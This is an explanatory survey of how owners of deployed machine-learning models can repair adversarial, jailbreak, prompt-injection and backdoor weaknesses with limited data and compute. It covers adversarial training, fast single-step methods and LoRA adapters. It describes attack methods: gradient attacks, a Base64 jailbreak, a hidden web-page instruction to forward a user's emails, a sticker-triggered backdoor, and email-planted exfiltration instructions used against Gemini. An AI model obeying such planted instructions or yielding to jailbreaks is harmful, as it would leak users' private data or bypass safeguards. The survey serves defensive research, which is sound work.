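# Repairing weaknesses in deployed machine-learning models with little data and compute

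## What goes wrong in a deployed model and what limits its repair

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples. Once it is in use, people come across inputs on which it fails, and some people search for them. An altered photograph gets the wrong label, or a cleverly worded request gets a chatbot to answer when it should have refused. Sometimes a secret mark in the input triggers behaviour that someone planted during training. Repair is any change the owner makes to a deployed model, or to the system around it, to remove a known weakness.

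A fault in a machine-learning model is spread over millions or billions of numbers, none of which means much alone, so it can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, as faults in ordinary software usually can. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model to correct the fault, but that takes data, computing power and time that the owner often lacks.

### Weights, loss and gradient

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on hidden faults in models from outside suppliers, writes a neural network as a function with adjustable parameters. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The matrix entries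 and constants are the adjustable parameters, together called the model's weights, θ.

Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives a poor answer on an input x whose true label is y. The loss is often the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

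The same calculation works on the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to x gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. Most attacks on image models start from this gradient.

### Finding an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The threat model defines how large the alteration may be, along with what the attacker may know and try. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) expresses the limit as a set of allowed images. For an image x that the model classifies correctly, a distance measure d and a number ε, the attacker may submit any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε. The image z is an adversarial example if the model's top class for it is no longer the right one. Very often d is the largest change to any single pixel value, so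 every pixel value may change by up to ε.

A model can mislabel an altered image even when ε, the limit on the change to each pixel value, is tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an ε of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. That ε corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explained the effect using a linear model, which computes a weighted total of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, an attacker can raise the total by εmn by adding ε to each value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each value with a negative weight. For a fixed ε, larger images allow a larger change in the total because they have more pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 0.007 moves the total by more than a thousand times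 the average size of a weight. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them nearly so because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

That reasoning leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 and made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The method is fast but gives a weaker attack, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it does not look for the smallest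 change that would work.

A stronger attack takes many small steps. The gradient describes the loss well only near the point where the attacker computed it, so it pays to move a little and compute it again. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

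where α is a small step and Π is the projection. In the per-pixel case, Π pulls any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence, short of proof, that attacks relying on gradients alone will seldom do much better.

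PGD can still fail, making a model look safer than it is. It stalls if the step size is badly chosen or if the network's outputs are scaled so that the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes, using only the model's outputs and no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower score than the original paper had reported, for 13 models by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence, but it has since become the usual test for image models. By 2022 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to rank more than 120 defences, according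 to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Some weaknesses are specific to language models. The definitions in most official use come from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user whose request for dangerous instructions is refused might send it again in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The model can often decode the string, but its safety training may have included few similar examples.

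Prompt injection exploits applications that join their own instructions and someone else's text into a single prompt. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the user's latest emails. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attack has succeeded without the attacker ever using the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instruction.

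A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that a secret trigger in the input switches on. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US traffic signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on it. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images, so a buyer's usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. Unlike the unintended weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is created deliberately by someone who knows the trigger, which the model's owner does not.

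### Four budgets

How much an owner can do about any of this depends on four separate budgets: data, compute, access to the weights, and time.

The owner of a deployed model often has very little data for repairing it, perhaps a few hundred examples of the failure and no copy of the original training set. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual reasons: the data may be private medical records or a supplier's intellectual property, privacy law may have required its deletion, or somebody may have lost it. Training data is also becoming less available for freely downloadable models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in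 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Compute has become scarcer relative to the size of models. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, takes days or weeks on good hardware, and SqueezeNet is tiny by present standards. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many weights as the average in 2020. Retraining may also be infeasible for models of any size that run on sensors and household devices, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PRUNE*, a paper on making models forget particular people's data.

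Access to a model's weights depends on the contract. A company that has downloaded a model can change any of its weights, but one that rents a model over the internet can usually change only the inputs and how it uses the outputs, unless the supplier sells further training as a service. Open weights also help attackers, who can compute gradients on them to create prompts and then try those prompts on closed models.

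The time available to repair a weakness runs from its discovery until someone exploits it, and can run out before the model is released. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a jailbreak already public for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from China, worked on the new model without modification. It also reported that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts, in areas including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

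Money can only partly make up for a lack of data or compute. An owner can rent processors by the hour, for example, but cannot buy back a deleted data set.

Full retraining is often impossible for the owner of a model obtained from a third party. It requires the original data, details of the training procedure and suitable hardware, and many owners took someone else's model because they lacked these. The supplier may not have them either. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models, so a user with a problem can be two or three steps removed from whoever holds the data. Even successful retraining produces a different model. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that it can change behaviour arbitrarily and introduce new faults, so the owner must retest everything that worked before.

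### Measuring a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack, and it means little unless the attack and the size of ε are given. For chat models, where "right" is harder to define, researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A per-attempt rate can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 64%.

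A defence that blocks inputs also blocks or flags some harmless ones, which are called false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would block or flag 10,000 of them.

Drawdown is the loss of performance that a repair causes on other inputs. The most obvious example is a fall in clean accuracy, but a language model can also get worse at arithmetic or Portuguese while its score on the owner's usual test stays the same. Li and colleagues define repair by two goals: the repaired model must label every input in the faulty set correctly, and its labels on all other data should change as little as possible. Sotoudeh and Thakur add that the correction should extend to inputs similar to the faulty ones and take little compute to find. Extending the correction to similar inputs matters most against an attacker, who has no reason to reuse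 the same image.

A repaired model's score under attack also depends on whether the attack was built before or after the repair. In a test with fixed attacks, the tester prepares attack inputs against the unrepaired model and reuses them on the repaired one. An adaptive attack is built against the repaired model by someone who knows the repair. Fixed attacks can make a repair look more effective than it is because they don't use this knowledge. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their hardened network scored 64% against attacks built for another network and 46% against PGD aimed at the network itself.

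### Two cases

A hypothetical delivery firm has bought a traffic-sign classifier for its vehicles. It has the weights, one graphics card and a few hundred pictures from its own cameras, but it never had the training data. Small alterations to the camera image can make the classifier misread signs. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic numbers for this problem. Neddo and colleagues adapted an 86-million-weight vision transformer, a common type of image model, to 56,521 pictures of signs in 21 classes. Before any repair, the model classified 97.74% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.76% under the FGSM attack, 75.14% under PGD and 73.65% under AutoAttack. Their repair is limited evidence for the firm's case, because they had about 39,600 training images rather than a few hundred and tested with fixed attacks.

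The second case is a company that runs a customer assistant on a chat model. A new jailbreak appears on a public forum on a Friday evening, and by Saturday the logs hold a handful of conversations in which it worked. Depending on its contract, the company may be unable to change the model's weights. It can judge a repair by the attack success rate of the jailbreak and its variants, and by the share of harmless questions that the assistant now refuses. It needs both measures because an assistant that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. *Rapid Response* (2024) scores defences against new jailbreaks on both.

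### Five views on what to do

The oldest view is that the owner should retrain the model on attacks, because its supporters believe that only a change throughout the weights gives lasting resistance. Another proposal needs fewer resources: it keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, which the owner can ship like a software patch. Advocates of targeted edits compute the smallest change to the weights that corrects the model's outputs on the inputs it gets wrong, aiming to leave its other behavior unchanged. Others would leave the model alone and clean each input before it arrives, hoping to remove whatever the attacker added. A final group assumes that new attacks will keep appearing and proposes filtering them with a separate classifier, updated from the first few examples of each.

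## Retraining the whole model on attacks

A filter in front of a classifier may stop the altered images attackers currently use, but the classifier will still mislabel any that get through. Supporters of retraining conclude that the owner should work on the model itself, because they see the weakness in the boundaries it has learned between classes. They argue that only training on attacks can move those boundaries to protect against a whole range of attacks at once, including ones nobody has tried yet.

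The history of image classifiers partly supports this view. Many defences that needed less compute looked effective until someone designed a stronger attack against them. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, listed adversarial training among the few defences that had survived a large round of such attacks the year before. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, wrote that training against PGD remained effective while other defences had been broken.

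In adversarial training, the owner generates adversarial examples during training and fits the model to them. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already had ordinary training, so it is the version that matters most for repair.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over examples (x, y) drawn from a data distribution D. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

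min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as every change of at most ε per pixel value, and δ is one of those changes. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful allowed change, and the outer minimisation is the owner's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little harm.

The claim about unseen attacks follows from this formula. If the largest loss over S is small for some image, no attack within S, however it was produced, can fool the model on that image. Nobody can compute this inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the guarantee depends on the evidence that PGD's many runs end at similar losses.

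The argument also does not cover changes outside S. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, object that adversarial training ties robustness to the attacks used in training and can even make a model more vulnerable to others. In their tests, a classifier trained with a form of adversarial training that needs little compute was only 20.9% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Some benefits do extend to changes not used in training, at least for random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples without random noise, then tested it on noisy pictures. Its accuracy was 75.9%, against 50.9% for the ordinary network.

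Whether training on attacks changes what a model has learned is less clear than its supporters suggest. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on corrupted images and examined its internals. Fine-tuning had changed which parts of the image the model attended to and how its answer formed from layer to layer. It had not fundamentally changed the model's sparse representations, a set of features of which only a few are active for any one image. This suggests the model may have learned to use its old features differently. Because the study used image corruptions, the result may not hold for training against PGD.

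### One training step and its cost

Suppose the owner trains on batches of 128 pictures and uses PGD with k = 10 steps. In each training step, PGD first starts from a random point within the limit ε and alters every picture ten times. The owner then runs the altered pictures through the network once more, computes the gradient, this time with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those pictures. When the same pictures come up again, the owner repeats the attack, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer fool the network.

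Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training with k attack steps therefore needs k + 1 pairs of passes for each pair in ordinary training, or 11 times the computation at k = 10. Shafahi and colleagues reported that a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, took 780 minutes to train ordinarily on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes to train against seven-step PGD. That is about seven times as long, close to the expected eight. The teams that had previously done adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, used 53 and 128 processors.

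The factor multiplies however much training the owner does, so it matters less for a small repair. If the delivery firm fine-tunes its traffic-sign classifier on 400 pictures for ten epochs (an epoch is one run through the training set), it processes 4,000 pictures, which takes 44,000 passes with ten-step PGD. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes more than that in a single epoch. The firm can do this fine-tuning on one graphics card, but robustness seems to need far more than 400 pictures.

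### Starting from a trained model

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed that owners need not train a model against attacks from the beginning. They had noticed that during long adversarial training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training pictures but peaks early on test pictures and then declines. A short period of adversarial training on an ordinary trained model might therefore work better than a long one. They used ten epochs of PGD training with an unusual schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The rate starts low to preserve the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, climbs for a few epochs, and then drops quickly before the network overfits.

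On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the fine-tuned network correctly classified 88.15% of ordinary pictures and 51.7% of pictures altered by a 20-step PGD attack, after 486 minutes of fine-tuning. The reported figures for full PGD training were 87.25%, 45.84% and 5,418 minutes. The claim that fine-tuning cuts training time tenfold comes from this comparison.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The figures for full training match those in Shafahi and colleagues' paper, which come from a different network and perhaps different hardware. The 486 minutes also appear to leave out the preceding ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Jeddi and colleagues reported about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same network and about 5,000 for full PGD training, so the total saving would be nearer fourfold. They also listed a rival method, ATTA, which reuses adversarial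 examples from earlier epochs and reached 50.96% on CIFAR-10 in 134 minutes with a slightly deeper network. They tested only with PGD, the same kind of attack they had trained on, and AutoAttack usually gives lower scores.

For an owner with a model already in use, though, the tenfold figure is the relevant one, because the ordinary training is already done. The closest test of that situation is on ImageNet, where Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a publicly available network for 32 hours, against roughly 280 for full PGD training. It scored 43.0% under attack at ε = 2/255, two points below full training. Starting from a network pretrained on about a billion loosely labelled images raised the score to 50.5%, with the same 32 hours of fine-tuning on only the standard ImageNet images. That set has over a million images, so the experiment doesn't show what an owner with a few hundred could achieve.

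Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, studied which stage of training needs to include attacks. They pretrained networks on puzzles that need no human labels, such as judging how far a picture had been rotated, and then fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-10. They trained with or without attacks at each stage. They also compared fine-tuning the whole network with fine-tuning only the part added after pretraining. The robust accuracies below are for the rotation puzzle, under 20-step PGD.

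| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole network, on attacks | 47.22% | 99 |
| Ordinary | Whole network, on attacks | 50.95% | 45 |
| On attacks | Whole network, on attacks | 50.40% | 46 |
| On attacks | Added part only, on attacks | 45.10% | 47 |
| On attacks | Whole network, ordinary | 0.00% | 92 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial fine-tuning supplies most of the robustness and that adversarial pretraining mainly speeds it up. Their own numbers hardly support the second half of that, since ordinary pretraining saved just as many epochs. This is good news for the owner of an ordinary model, who loses little by not having started with a robust one. The advantage of updating the whole network was larger with the other two puzzles, at 13 and 17 percentage points, which fits the view that a lasting change has to reach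 all the weights. (Repairs that update only a few weights have had their own successes since.)

The last row of the table shows that a network trained to resist attacks lost all of that resistance after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that repairs a model and later adapts it to a new product line will probably have to repeat the repair.

Fine-tuning can also change a model too little to make it robust. Hou and colleagues wanted to make a network robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures, as adversarial training usually does. They mixed clean and attacked pictures in equal numbers and concentrated each attack on the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. Their ResNet-50 kept its clean accuracy, at 93.8%. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 45.0% to 64.9% at ε = 2/255, but only from 5.6% to 10.9% at ε = 8/255. These figures may overstate its robustness, because ordinary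 networks usually score zero at 8/255, and an attack that leaves one at 5.6% is probably weak.

More recent work applies adversarial fine-tuning to general-purpose models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and can classify pictures into categories it was never explicitly taught. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the usual method fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacks generated during training, using labelled pictures from a substitute classification data set. The model's owner therefore doesn't need the original training data.

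### Reusing gradients and taking a single step

The other way to save computation is to use less of it on each attack. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also yield the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Their "free" adversarial training uses both gradients to update the weights and the alteration δ together after each pass. It trains on each batch m times in a row so that δ can build up into a strong attack, and it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. Each new batch starts with the δ from the previous one.

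With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, almost exactly as long as ordinary training, and produced a network with 46.82% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training took seven times as long and reached 45.84%. With m = 2, free training reached only 33.92%, because each alteration had too little time to develop. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network to 40% accuracy under attack in two days on four processors.

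Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, the single-step attack that most researchers had dismissed as too weak to train on, and changed its starting point. Their "fast" adversarial training starts from a random point within the limit ε of the original picture, rather than from the picture itself, takes one step of size 1.25ε and pulls the result back inside the limit. Each batch needs two passes, one for the attack and one to update the weights. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, and an ImageNet classifier to 43%, at ε = 2/255, in 12 hours.

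Most of that saving came from general methods for training networks quickly, which Wong and colleagues used alongside the single-step attack. These included lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls in a cycle. With the same methods, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes, compared with nearly 5,000 for Mądry and colleagues' original, which used a different network. The single-step attack reduced the time further, to 12 minutes, but it also lowered accuracy under attack from 50.69% to 46.06%, so an owner who can spare the extra hour would do better with PGD.

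### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through an apparently normal run of single-step training, a network can lose nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They produced it by either removing the random start or raising the step size to 2ε, and each change left the finished network with 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

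Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse in a run of plain FGSM training, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose during the collapse, so an owner watching the usual measures would have thought that training was going well. A weaker test would also have misled the owner, because accuracy under three-step PGD climbed to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

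Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *SORA*. FGSM always takes a step of the same size, so the network can reduce its training loss by learning the right answer only at that distance from the picture. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. It did well at 6/255, close to the 8/255 it had trained on, but badly at 2/255, which should be easier to withstand. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the places in between where the network is wrong. Once the network has collapsed, the training attack no longer raises the loss, so the network is in effect training on unattacked pictures.

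Researchers have proposed many remedies:

- **Stopping early.** The owner keeps the weights from before the collapse. In Wong and colleagues' tests this rescued plain FGSM training, but left it at 38.86%, because training ended before the network had learned all it could.
- **A random start.** This often only postpones the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* reports that it delayed the collapse in a 2022 experiment from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that it fails at larger values of ε.
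- **A few batches of PGD.** In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), switching to PGD for a few batches after each collapse restored robustness, and the network ended up robust after several collapses and recoveries.
- **Gradient alignment.** A method called GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at neighbouring points disagree, which keeps the loss close to a straight line around each picture. It works on standard tests but more than doubles the training time.
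- **Adapting the step.** Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient from the attack with the gradient from the weight update, both of which training already computes. In their example the two began to diverge about 50 batches before the collapse became visible. Their method, SORA, shortens the attack step when this happens.
- **Resetting the weights.** Pan keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts more slowly than the weights themselves, and returns to it whenever accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best.

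A remedy that works on one data set may fail on another. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and attacked them with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was below 2% with two earlier remedies that perform well on CIFAR-10, and 35.54% with SORA. A hospital or the delivery firm, whose pictures look nothing like CIFAR-10, therefore has a strong reason to test with PGD throughout training.

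Pan's remedy is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. One run finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack when the threshold was eight points, but with only 7.94% when it was ten, because the run reset one epoch later, to an average that the collapse had already contaminated. None of Pan's four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, but as Pan acknowledges, four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

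### The best results so far

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, training schedules and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty of the methods under the same conditions: a small network (ResNet-18), 100 epochs, no extra data and ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the time taken on CIFAR-10 for some of these methods and for a later one by Pan.

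| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 33 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 |
| Fast (FGSM with random start) | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 |

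Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against PGD on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on CIFAR-100, another example of how success on one dataset can transfer poorly to another. LIET, which keeps information about the correct label out of the attack, does well on both. The best single-step methods now match PGD training in about half the time or less. Averaging the weights takes almost no extra compute and added six points to PGD training's score on CIFAR-10, which is larger than most of the differences between the more elaborate remedies.

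Other models have reached much higher scores with much more computation. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at the same ε without restricting their size or data. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on that list, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported about 74% under AutoAttack in 2024. It has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Stalder and colleagues reached an intermediate score of 58.28% with a much smaller network of 28 layers, trained for 400 epochs with the help of a million artificial pictures. They also built a large network that adds noise to each picture and smooths it before classifying it. This network ranked second under AutoAttack and needed about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences.

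Pan and Yao doubt that the top scores reflect better training methods. The leading entries increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of artificial images, and with so many, some may closely resemble the test images and inflate the scores. Few model owners could reproduce these entries anyway. Even the best network fails on about a quarter of attacked images, though the task has only ten classes and the images are very small.

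### Language models

The min-max objective applies to language models too, but the inner problem is harder. PGD makes small changes to an input, such as brightening a pixel slightly. It can't be used on text directly because words can't be changed by small amounts. Finding a strong attack instead means searching through many possible prompts and running the model on each. The two main options are to spend the compute on this search or to attack the model's internal representations of the text instead of the text itself.

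*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind took the first route with its Gemini models. In the main test, Gemini acts as an assistant that can read and send email. An attacker plants instructions in an email the assistant will read, to make it send the attacker private details from the user's conversation. Programs wrote candidate instructions and refined them based on Gemini's responses. The team then fine-tuned Gemini on successful attacks, each paired with the correct response, which was to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's request.

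Shi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with adaptive attacks, in which the same kinds of program searched again for instructions that worked on it. The model resisted attacks better than before and kept its general abilities, but some attacks still succeeded. They treat adversarial fine-tuning as one of several layers of protection and keep running new attacks as the models change. A company that rents its customer assistant would usually have to wait for its supplier to fine-tune the model this way.

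Latent adversarial training takes the second route. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. Unlike words, activations can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. If f computes the activations at some layer and g computes the output from them, the objective becomes

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L( g_θ( f_θ(x) + δ ), y ) ]

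where δ now alters the activations and ‖δ‖ measures its size. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at particular failures. For a harmful request, the inner step looks for the change in activations that makes the model most likely to comply. The outer step then trains the model to refuse in spite of that change, while training on ordinary conversations preserves its other behaviour.

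Training against these internal states may protect the model from prompts nobody has written, if many differently worded jailbreaks push it into similar states. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models resisted several known kinds of jailbreak better than models trained with R2D2, an earlier method that searches for attacks in text, and that their training used orders of magnitude less compute. The method also helped remove backdoors when the trainers did not know the trigger. But because attackers can send only text, the model may learn to resist some internal changes that no prompt could produce. Some prompts may still produce changes larger than ε, or of a kind the training never reached.

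## Training a small add-on or a few weights

Retraining changes every weight, so each repair produces a complete new model that the owner must store, test and send to everyone who uses the old one. Supporters of small repairs would rather follow the makers of operating systems, who send out small patches as people find holes and withdraw any patch that causes trouble. A model's owner could do much the same by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of new ones.

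Small repairs are easier to distribute. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, built a 4.71-megabyte patch for Llama-2-7B, a language model that takes up about 13 gigabytes. On a 100-megabit connection, a customer needs about 19 minutes to download the model and less than a second to download the patch. This matters most for phones and equipment with slow connections. A patch that stays separate from the model is also easy to withdraw, because removing it restores the original exactly. Stacking patches has proved much harder, and training a small patch doesn't always take less computation.

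### Low-rank adaptation

The best-known add-on is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes

Wx + ABx

If W has u rows and v columns, A has u rows and r columns, and B has r rows and v columns. The number r is the rank, and 16 is a common choice. Training adjusts only A and B.

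Many of the matrices in a standard vision transformer are 768 × 768, so each has 589,824 weights. A rank-16 adapter for one of them has 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576 weights, about 4% as many. Adapters for 24 such matrices therefore have as many weights in total as one full matrix.

This saving makes the correction less flexible. B reduces 768 numbers to 16, and A maps those 16 back to 768. The correction can change any entry of W, but not all of them independently, and it can shift the layer's output in only 16 directions. That is usually enough to teach a model a new task, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough to make a model resist attacks.

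Since AB has the same shape as W, the owner can add it to W after training, and the repaired model runs as fast as the original. Keeping the adapter separate makes it easier to remove but adds computation to every layer. Arif and colleagues measured a 24% slowdown with rank-16 adapters on Llama-2-7B, presumably because they kept the adapters separate.

### One adapter for each attack

Neddo and colleagues applied the idea of security patches to their traffic-sign classifier. Of the five attacks they used, three (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The other two covered part of the sign with a circular or square sticker with a pattern computed to cause errors. The researchers pasted each sticker at a random position, at 10 to 50% of the picture's size. They ran all the attacks in software and did not put printed stickers on real signs.

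For each attack, Neddo and colleagues used the unpatched model to alter the training pictures, then froze the model's weights and trained a rank-16 adapter for four epochs to give the altered pictures their correct labels. They altered the pictures only once, whereas the min-max objective requires new alterations after every update. Training therefore takes less compute, and they report that it was up to 15 times faster than retraining. The table gives the vision transformer's accuracy with no adapter and with each of the five adapters.

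| Adapter trained on | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Square sticker | Circular sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 97.74% | 89.76% | 75.14% | 89.14% | 94.33% | 73.65% |
| FGSM | 99.25% | 98.27% | 92.28% | 91.83% | 96.66% | 90.70% |
| PGD | 98.95% | 96.35% | 98.38% | 93.93% | 97.48% | 96.95% |
| Square sticker | 98.98% | 92.66% | 75.84% | 98.45% | 98.72% | 75.38% |
| Circular sticker | 99.07% | 93.41% | 78.21% | 98.30% | 98.77% | 77.50% |
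| AutoAttack | 98.99% | 97.59% | 98.51% | 93.57% | 97.28% | 97.92% |

Every adapter raised accuracy to about 98% or more on the attack it was trained on. An adapter for one sticker worked almost as well on the other, and the PGD and AutoAttack adapters were nearly interchangeable. But an adapter for one kind of attack won't necessarily protect against a different kind. The square-sticker adapter raised accuracy under PGD by less than a percentage point. The same kind of adapter helped more on Swin, a second vision transformer, where it raised accuracy under PGD from 89.01% to 95.48%.

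Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose by more than one percentage point with every adapter. The original model had evidently not learned all it could about traffic signs, so some of the improvement under attack may come simply from more training. Training an adapter on unaltered pictures would have shown how much, but Neddo and colleagues don't report doing this.

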